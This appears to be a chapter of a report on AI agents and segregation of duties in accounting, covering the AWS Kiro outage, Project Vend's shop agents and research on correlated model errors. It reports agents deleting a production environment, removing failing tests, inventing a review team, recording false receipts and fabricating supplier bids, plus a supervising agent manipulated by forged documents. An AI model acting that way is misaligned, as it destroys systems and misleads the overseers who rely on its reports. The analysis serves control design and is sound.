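In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a disruption involving its AI coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's findings, which conflict with Amazon's account on several points.

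| Point | Financial Times, as summarized by The Decoder | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, in the form of misconfigured access controls |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief event that affected one service in one region |
| Permissions | AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
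| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts |
| Second incident | Employees confirmed one that involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect a customer-facing AWS service |

In its public response, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It said the interrupted service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon described a loss of service and did not mention wrong figures, so the incident is evidence about the control of changes but not about misstated accounts.

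The two explanations are compatible, because an engineer's role can be too broad and an agent that inherits the role can use it badly. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permission would have allowed that, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted the environment. Accounting systems that run agents with a user's rights carry a similar risk if those rights are too broad.

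Kiro's default request for authorization would not have provided segregation of duties either if it went to the engineer who assigned the task, because the same person would have requested and approved the work. GitHub does not count a requester's approval of Copilot's work.

After the incident, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. Amazon has not explained exactly what the peer approves. If the peer approves only the engineer's access, an agent that inherits that access could still delete a system without a second person approving the deletion. Peer review of each change would require that second approval.

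Amazon's retail website had a separate series of outages in March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in one outage and 6.3 million in another. According to Financial Times reporting that Roytburg (2026) describes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had inferred bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

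Several outlets reported on internal Amazon documents describing a 90-day program that requires engineers to get additional approvals and document their changes more fully for about 335 critical retail systems. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It also disputes reports that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. These accounts could be consistent if the extra approvals apply to every change to a critical system, whether or not an engineer used AI. Such a rule also makes more sense for a ledger than one limited to AI-assisted changes, because the damage from a bad change depends on what the system does, and developers may not record whether an agent helped them.

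### How much code agents write, and who reads it

Anthropic, which sells coding agents, said in March 2026 that AI generated between 70 and 90 percent of its own code, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026). The share is probably lower at most other companies. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that Copilot has processed more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. An agent may be reviewing a person's code, so the one-in-five figure does not measure the share of changes that agents write.

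People's capacity to review code has not grown as fast as agents' capacity to write it. GitHub notes that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, and suggests a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's pull request. If each session produces one pull request, a colleague needs two hours to review one developer's morning output. A single qualified reviewer would need ten hours to cover five such developers. Ten minutes is GitHub's recommendation, not a measured average, and a change to a ledger may well take longer to review. Copilot usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds, which makes it tempting to rely on its approval. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression.

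Evidence on defects suggests that code written by agents needs at least as much review as code written by people. CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. Nolan reported both findings in March, and newer models may do better.

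*More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study that GitHub also cites, found that agents' changes contained more redundant code than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving them. In earlier interviews, developers had told GitHub that they scrutinized AI-written code as closely as a colleague's. Both findings could be right if reviewers check both kinds of code equally closely but find less to object to in code that looks clean.

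Software changes usually go through automated tests before they go live. According to GitHub, an agent whose code fails a test will sometimes remove or skip the test, a fault similar to the forced reconciliations in Penrose's trial. At the manufacturer, an agent might delete the test that checks whether the program blocks an invoice with no goods receipt. The record would then show that every test passed. GitHub advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests. The manufacturer could enforce this by requiring a named team to approve changes to the test files.

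GitHub did not say how many companies have let Copilot's approvals count. It advises treating automated review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for a person's review. According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub launched a more thorough tier on November 30, 2026, that combines several independent AI reviewers and is meant for high-stakes changes.

### Auditing an AI reviewer's approval

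The PCAOB's AS 2201 has no specific test for an AI reviewer's approval of code, so an auditor has to apply the general tests of authority and competence. Authority is fairly easy to check, because an administrator must have turned the feature on and the settings show which files it covers. For competence, the company could plant known faults in test pull requests and count how many Copilot catches. At least one test should resemble the lot-size fix, in which the code does what the developer asked but the request is wrong.

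The auditor also needs to know who requested each change. The matching fix would look properly segregated on a list of authors and approvers if Copilot's agent wrote it and Copilot's review tool approved it. The manufacturer could add the requester, the person who merged the change and any administrator's bypass to that list, then have software flag every change to financial systems that involved only one person. The software can check every change, so the auditor would not have to rely on a sample to find these cases. An accountant or a second developer could then review the flagged changes, ideally before release.

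## An experimental shop where one agent supervised another

Anthropic ran a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. One agent had to ask another for permission while still dealing with the customer, whereas an AI code reviewer judges finished work.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a first phase of about a month. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It could search the web, contact wholesalers, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

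Claudius quickly found suppliers for obscure products but lost money. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many of them and pricing them below what it had paid. When an employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius said it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Claudius set the prices, granted the exceptions and kept the notes, so no one else had to approve its decisions.

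### The supervising agent

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, covers the next phase, in which Claudius gained a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund explain that Claudius tended to agree to whatever customers asked for, so they instructed Seymour to put profit first. This instruction was a crude version of the tone that senior managers set in COSO's control environment.

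Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on a Slack channel. Seymour wrote in one message that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50 percent, so an item that cost $10 would have to sell for at least $20.

The maker and the checker had different instructions, but Anthropic says they had the same underlying model. It used Claude Sonnet 4.0 for this phase and later Sonnet 4.5. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also lists Claude 4 Sonnet for both roles in a shop with this hierarchy.

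After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight for every one it refused.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a checker is failing. A finance manager who approves 98 percent of invoices may be doing the job well if 98 percent of them are correct. Suppose Seymour handled 900 requests and refused 100. If 300 deserved refusal, it caught at most a third of them, but if only 100 did, it could have caught them all. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests were justified.

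It does report that other concessions grew, with refunds tripling and store credits doubling. Each refund or credit gave up all the revenue from a sale. The table applies the reported changes to invented monthly amounts.

| Concession | Reported change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | 100 at $3 = $300 | 20 at $3 = $60 |
| Free items | Halved | 20 at $5 = $100 | 10 at $5 = $50 |
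| Refunds | Tripled | 10 at $15 = $150 | 30 at $15 = $450 |
| Store credits | Doubled | 10 at $15 = $150 | 20 at $15 = $300 |
| Total | | $700 | $860 |

In this example the shop gives away $160 more each month, even though discounts have almost disappeared. Anthropic publishes no dollar totals, so the actual amount given away could have risen or fallen, but the company suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour. The pump manufacturer could have the same problem if it told an approving agent to refuse price increases and the agent then approved the same amount as a rush fee. A limit on the total of all exceptions would prevent that.

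### How the supervisor gave way

In a typical exchange described by Backlund, Seymour began by insisting on margins, Claudius replied that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour agreed to an exception. After enough messages, the two agents took the same position. Seymour learned about the customer's case from Claudius, which was arguing for the discount, much as an approving agent might rely on an orchestrator's summary of an invoice.

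Petersson hypothesizes that both agents were still helpful assistants because they had been trained to be. When they talked for hours, each one's context filled with the other's messages instead of outside facts. Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, which lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes by the agents' own count, they celebrated going from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline". Andon Labs found that agents' language was often most grandiose when they wrote to each other, and that in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. A company that measured supervision by counting messages between maker and checker would have overrated the supervision that night.

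The supervisor's routine messages weren't reliable either. In one that Anthropic reprints, Seymour gives a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80, so Seymour was off by $63.55, a small error that a spreadsheet formula would have prevented.

Both agents also missed the same problems in a proposed contract. An employee asked the shop to fix a price for onions in January. Seymour suggested $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, with the two sides later settling any difference from the market price. Neither agent objected until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Two human shopkeepers might well have missed such an obscure law, but the price was a more telling mistake. Seymour was there to protect the shop's margin, and $0.65 left none because it was the midpoint of Seymour's wholesale estimates.

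Anthropic concluded that pressure from Seymour, the supervisor, "wasn't much help" and that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. It found the shared blind spots unsurprising because both agents ran on the same model. In a company video transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker suggests that using Claude for both roles was "just too similar". That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no trial with a different model as supervisor. Poor instructions could also explain some of the trouble, since firmer prompts later stopped the all-night conversations.

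### Procedures and records compared with supervision

Anthropic writes that it had rediscovered "that bureaucracy matters", and it counts a simple procedure among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

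| Change | What it added | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery check | Facts from suppliers | The agent's prompt required it, so the agent might skip it |
| Cost shown in the inventory | A warning that a price is too low | The agent could still sell below cost |
| Customer management software | A lasting record of orders and customers | The record is only as good as its entries |
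| Payment links | Money collected before the shop orders | The price may still be wrong |
| A person's check before purchases | A decision from outside the model | It takes staff time |
| Seymour's approval | A second judgment | It used the same model and relied on Claudius's account |

The first three changes gave Claudius information it had lacked. If the inventory shows that a cube cost $40, a price of $30 looks wrong however sympathetic the customer is. Seymour's approval mostly added another opinion about the same story. But Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so its ranking of them is a judgment by the people who ran the shop.

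Anthropic also added an agent that designed and sold custom merchandise. The company considered this agent more successful than Seymour, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Claudius and the merchandise agent divided the work, but this was not segregation of duties in the accounting sense because neither had to check the other.

Human intervention worked better in the cases Andon Labs describes. One agent launched a promotion that priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had taken on about $493,000 in costs against $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. Another time, people impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because a person still had to complete every purchase.

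An agent may also describe a review that never took place. Petersson asked another of Andon Labs' agents, running on the open model gpt-oss-20b, who made sure its prices were fair. It named four members of a nonexistent pricing team and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every change. An auditor who asked that question during a walkthrough and checked nothing else would have recorded a working dual authorization.

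A more basic flaw in Seymour's authority was that Claudius had to read a message before it could obey. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that it had seen no case of an operations agent overruling or sidestepping the chief executive agent. By the 2026 interview, the agents could buy things online themselves, and Backlund recalled Seymour ordering Claudius not to buy something. Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it before reading the message. Under real dual authorization, the purchasing system would have held the transaction until it had both approvals.

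Procedures also need to be stored outside the agent's memory. Luna, an agent that manages a later Andon Labs store in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop over three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), republished in full by To Vima, describes the results. The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and had no supervisor. It followed its rules while it had only a handful of users. After nearly 70 journalists gained access, some used long arguments and false claims about company rules to get every price cut to zero. At one point the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.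 The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned a PlayStation that the agent had bought.

A week into the trial, the newsroom switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour in charge. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special orders. Then a journalist gave Claudius forged documents that purported to suspend Seymour's authority. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the suspension after the two discussed it, and everything was free again. Seymour's supervision of Claudius ended because of a message that Claudius itself delivered. This could not have happened if Seymour's powers had depended on a record that the agents and customers could not change.

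Anthropic and Andon Labs offered an explanation other than the similarity of the models. They said Claudius might have lost track of its goals and limits because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had filled up. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. If a full context window was the cause, two different models could fail in the same way. A company could reduce that risk by starting a fresh copy of the approving agent for each request and giving it only the rules and the documents.

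### How far the evidence goes

Project Vend was a very small business. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines at several companies, with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. Many customers were trying to trick the agents for fun, and Andon Labs accepts that this made the experiment somewhat less realistic. A dishonest pump supplier has more to gain than an office worker who wants a free snack, but most suppliers send honest invoices.

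The experiment also had no comparison shop without a supervisor. During the second phase Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts and opened more locations, and it concedes that the phases were not clearly separated. Its employees also grew tired of asking for deals. Any of these changes could have reduced discounts without Seymour. The eight-to-one ratio therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an approving agent would let a bad invoice through. The trials do show that telling a second agent to be strict does not guarantee that it will restrain the first.

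The models are now old, and Andon Labs reports better results with newer ones. Backlund says that Seymour now runs new projects while Claudius handles daily requests and is less likely to quote prices that are too low. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson doubts people could run the office machine much better. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested another Andon Labs agent, it rejected a forged letter. But it lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, which in a purchasing system would be a false goods receipt.

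Newer models can also fail in the opposite direction. Andon Labs had three of them run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A supervisor built to stop discounts would have had little to refuse. The agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

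The pump manufacturer could run a better-controlled test than Anthropic did. It could collect 900 past exception requests and have accountants decide which ones should have been refused. The approving agent would then judge each request twice, once with the matching agent's explanation attached and once with only the documents. If it refuses fewer of the requests the accountants marked for refusal when it reads the explanation, the company should stop sending explanations.

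## How much a second agent's approval adds

Project Vend could not show how much a supervising agent's approval added. At the pump manufacturer, a second approval adds only as much as the second reviewer's ability to catch faulty invoices that the first reviewer missed. A short formula shows how quickly that ability falls when both reviewers tend to miss the same invoices.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

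Suppose the first reviewer misses a faulty invoice with probability *p*₁, the second misses it with probability *p*₂, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss the invoice is *p*₁*p*₂. When each misses 5 percent of faulty invoices, that chance is 0.25 percent, or one faulty invoice in 400. The rest of the formula is the probability that shared errors add, which is the correlation multiplied by the square root. Each *p*(1 − *p*) under the square root is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a reviewer misses the invoice. At 5 percent each, the square root is 0.0475. The correlation is 0 when the reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 when they always miss the same invoices.

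If *r* is 0.6, shared errors add 0.6 × 0.0475, or 2.85 percentage points, to the 0.25 percent of faulty invoices that both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent. Together they then miss 3.1 percent. Since the first reviewer misses 5 percent, the second misses 62 percent of the invoices the first missed and catches 38 percent, compared with the 95 percent it catches when working alone.

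Suppose the manufacturer receives 1,000 faulty invoices a year and each reviewer misses 5 percent of them.

| Correlation | Both miss | Faulty invoices paid, on average | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 12 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 21.5 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 31 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 40.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 100% |

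The same arithmetic works for a maker and a checker. Here *p*₁ is the share of invoices the maker gets wrong, and *p*₂ is the share the checker would get wrong if it did the match itself. Suppose both are 1 percent, so the maker gets 750 of the company's 75,000 invoices wrong each year. An independent checker would leave about eight of those errors in the ledger, but a checker whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the maker's would leave 453.

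If the maker and checker have the same error rate *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the checker misses a share of the maker's errors equal to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). As *p* gets small, this share approaches *r*. When *p* is already small, a more accurate model makes fewer errors, but a second agent on that model catches about the same share of them unless the correlation also falls.

### How independent people are

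The formula describes honest mistakes, but companies also want a second approver to stop deliberate wrongdoing. Economists have tested this "four-eyes principle" in laboratory bribery games, in which one participant can pay another for a decision that harms others. In the original version of the game, a corrupt pair had a 0.3 percent chance of being caught and excluded from the experiment.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, added the principle to a standard corruption game and found that corrupt behavior increased. Team members' messages suggest that this happened because the wish to maximize individual profit dominated their discussions and crowded out altruistic arguments. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. They found no effect when participants played once and fewer bribes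 when they played repeatedly. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

Participants in a laboratory game can't lose their careers over a bad decision, so these games probably understate the effect of a second approver in a company. But they show that two people who discuss a decision can talk each other into the wrong one. The manufacturer's finance manager and controller should each reach a decision before discussing it, and the same rule makes sense for two agents.

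The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects reports of real frauds from members who investigated them. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Loss at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
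| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

Almost half of the frauds involved collusion. In manufacturing the share was 63 percent, the highest of any industry with at least 50 cases. Other employees made up 48 percent of the accomplices and vendors 29 percent. The median loss was $240,000 when a vendor took part and $200,000 when another employee did.

These figures do not show that segregation of duties fails half the time, because they leave out thefts that employees abandoned for lack of an accomplice and frauds that nobody discovered. Larger schemes may also need more people, which would raise the losses in collusive cases even if collusion did not help anyone get past controls. Still, when a company replaces two human approvers with two agents, the safeguard it gives up is already imperfect.

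Replacing a clerk with an agent may remove a source of fraud tips. ACFE found that tips exposed 43 percent of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and that 55 percent of tips came from employees. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the cases. A clerk can report something odd in the warehouse or a colleague's boast, but an agent that sees only three documents wouldn't learn of either.

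### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured honest mistakes much more thoroughly in AI models than in accountants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

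This agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula. It matters when a company compares two agents' answers. If the matching agent misreads the pump invoice as 20 pumps and a second agent misreads it as 2, the disagreement stops the payment. The payment goes through if both misread it as 20.

Agreement on wrong answers can be higher still in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted.

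*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between different models' errors. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), converts the correlation *r* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent judges. By the same formula, two approvers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones.

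Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the 100 human answers to each item. On three sets of questions, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations on the same sets were 0.33 to 0.39. However, this comparison favors people, because random draws from a crowd can be correlated only through an item's difficulty, while a finance manager and a controller also share training, a boss and a month-end deadline.

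The newest measurements cover far more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, pick the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. The models were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

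When two models each have an 8 percent error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second model misses about 60 percent of the first model's errors. The correlation could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 0.68, which puts that share between 47 and 71 percent. The uncertainty is large because accurate models make few errors, about 32 each in this test.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the key is wrong and two models err independently on 6 percent of the items. The measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.2 instead of 0. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10 percent of the key for a group of less accurate models, the correlation barely changed. But key mistakes affect the accurate models more, so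 their true correlation may be somewhat below 0.56.

Several studies nonetheless had similar results. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Hossain and colleagues tested whether this could be because good models fail only on the hardest items. When they adjusted for each item's difficulty, the correlation on the 400 pairs stayed almost unchanged.

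### How models judge their own errors

A checker can share a maker's mistake, and it can also be too generous to work that resembles its own. Earlier researchers had found that models favor their own output, as Epoch AI's staff also noticed. Goel and colleagues found that models also favor the output of other models that make similar mistakes. They had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were.

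In one comparison, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent, so the judge had rated the weaker model from its own family higher.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to pass wrong answers from their own family. Self-checking may have added little partly because newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' answers, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families.

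In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images, then each judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

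Even when the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they still repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79 percent of cases. At the manufacturer, an approving agent that repeats the match from scratch may look independent but may still misread "two lots of 20" in the same way the matching agent did.

These medical models are much smaller than those a finance department would buy, and reading an X-ray is harder than reading an invoice. The size of the effect will probably differ in finance, but a company should assume the effect exists until its own tests show otherwise.

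### What lowers the correlation

The obvious remedy is to buy the second agent from another vendor. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the best evidence that this helps. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. In the main comparison, one review by the same model in a fresh session found 56 errors. Adding a second review by that model raised the total to 64, while adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

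The other vendor's model therefore caught 29 more errors, while a repeat review caught eight more. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The chosen runs were also among the more favorable ones. Other mixed pairs found as few as 67 of the 150 errors, and even the best pair found only 85.

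The studies disagree on how much a new vendor matters, but they agree that a new prompt does little.

| Change to the second reviewer | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Different developer | Kohli: correlation about 0.05 lower |
| Different developer, recent top models | Hossain and colleagues: no reduction (0.42 between companies, 0.40 among Google's Gemini models) |
| Different developer, multiple-choice questions | Kim and colleagues: same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points less often |
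| Reworded prompt | Kohli: no reduction (0.39 in both versions) |
| Written step-by-step reasoning | Kohli: correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.46 |
| Fresh session instead of the original conversation | Song: no significant improvement |
| Separate reviewing role for the same model | Song: no significant improvement over a plain fresh session |
| Much weaker model | Hossain and colleagues: correlation of 0.07 with top models |

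These measurements suggest that KPMG's warning about flaws in a shared model often applies to models from different vendors too. Using a different kind of AI system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found correlated errors across both kinds and across vendors.

A much weaker model would catch only slightly more errors as the checker than a top model from another company, even though the correlation almost disappears. The weak models in that test were right only 66 percent of the time, against 89 percent for the six top models. By the formula, a weak checker would miss 43 percent of a top model's errors, compared with 48 percent for the other company's top model. It would also wrongly reject a third of the correct decisions. At the manufacturer, that would send about 100 good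 invoices a day to a clerk.

Giving the checker different evidence is more promising, although none of these studies measured it on business documents. Jin and colleagues turned each accepted answer into one narrow question about the image and based the verdict only on the answer to that question. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1 percent of the right ones. For the pump invoice, a narrow question would be whether the part numbers on the delivery note and the order match. An agent that has to quote both numbers is less able to repeat a general impression that the goods match.

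### Shared mistakes, shared control and coordination

A measured correlation covers only the errors both agents make on ordinary documents. Two other threats can defeat a pair that looks independent in such a test.

An administrator who can edit both agents, or a corrupted document that both agents read, can make both approve the same bad invoice. Suppose each agent ordinarily misses 5 percent of faulty invoices, independently of the other, so that both miss 0.25 percent. If a common cause makes both agents approve one faulty invoice in 100, the joint rate rises to about 1.25 percent, five times as high. A test on past invoices would reveal this risk only if they included such a case.

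Using models from two vendors offers limited protection against deliberate manipulation. The models may react differently to an instruction hidden in an invoice, but both will accept a forged receipt with no visible flaw, and both will follow prompts rewritten by the same administrator. Separate administrators and separate sources of evidence address this threat directly.

Agents might also coordinate to get a transaction approved, and neither separate logins nor a low correlation on ordinary errors would rule this out.

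### Five designs for the pump invoice

The manufacturer can pair its first agent with the same model, another vendor's model, a fixed rule, a person or outside evidence. The next table shows how each pairing would probably handle four problems with the $48,000 invoice, assuming the first agent missed each one.

| Second check | Amount entered as $84,000 | "Two lots of 20" are a cheaper pump | Criminal has changed the bank account | Goods receipt is forged |
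|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Might catch it | Often repeats the mistake | Misses it if it compares only order, receipt and invoice | Misses it |
| Another vendor's model | Probably catches it | Sometimes catches it | Misses it if it compares only order, receipt and invoice | Misses it |
| Fixed rule comparing totals | Always catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Person | Catches it by reading the file | Catches it with knowledge of pumps | Catches it by phoning the supplier | Catches it by asking the warehouse |
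| Bank's confirmation of the account holder | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the name is wrong | Misses it |

The fixed rule and the bank confirmation each catch only one of the four problems, but neither depends on a language model's reading of the documents. The bank's records do not come from the supplier's email, so whoever altered the invoice cannot alter them too. Other outside evidence would catch other problems; a stock count by someone outside the warehouse, for example, would expose the forged receipt.

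COSO's multi-model validation corresponds to the row for another vendor's model, which improves on running the same model again mainly for problems of interpretation.

A person who actually reviews the invoices can add more than any other second check in the table. Suppose a good agent misses 5 percent of faulty invoices, a careful finance manager misses 20 percent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, an assumption based on estimates for pairs of people. Of 1,000 faulty invoices, 19 would get past both. If the second reviewer were instead another vendor's model with a 5 percent miss rate and a correlation of 0.56, 29 would get past both. The manager is the better second reviewer, despite missing more invoices overall, because the manager's misses overlap less with the agent's.

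If the manager hurries and misses half of the faulty invoices, 36 get through, and the second model becomes the better choice despite the manager's independence.

The manufacturer should therefore combine inexpensive checks on the pump invoice that fail for different reasons. A fixed rule can compare the total with the order, the bank can confirm the account holder, and a model from a second vendor can read the descriptions and send disagreements to a clerk. The finance manager and the controller should still approve the invoice because it exceeds $25,000. The company's dual-authorization rule requires two separate judgments, and two agents with a correlation near 0.6 do not provide them.

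### What agents do better

A second agent can be useful even if it is not independent of the first, because it can check every invoice. The manufacturer's managers see only the 24 a day that exceed $25,000, which are 8 percent of the total. If errors are spread evenly, a careful manager who catches 63 percent of the first agent's misses among those invoices would catch 5 percent of its misses overall. The second vendor's model would catch 42 percent of the misses across all invoices, so it would stop about eight times as many bad payments.

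The second model could easily save more than it costs. Of 1,000 faulty invoices a year, it would stop 21 that the first had passed, saving about $141,000 at an average overpayment of $6,700. Checking all 75,000 invoices would cost $75,000 even at a dollar each. The managers still matter because their 24 invoices are the largest, and one bad payment among them can cost more than dozens of small ones.

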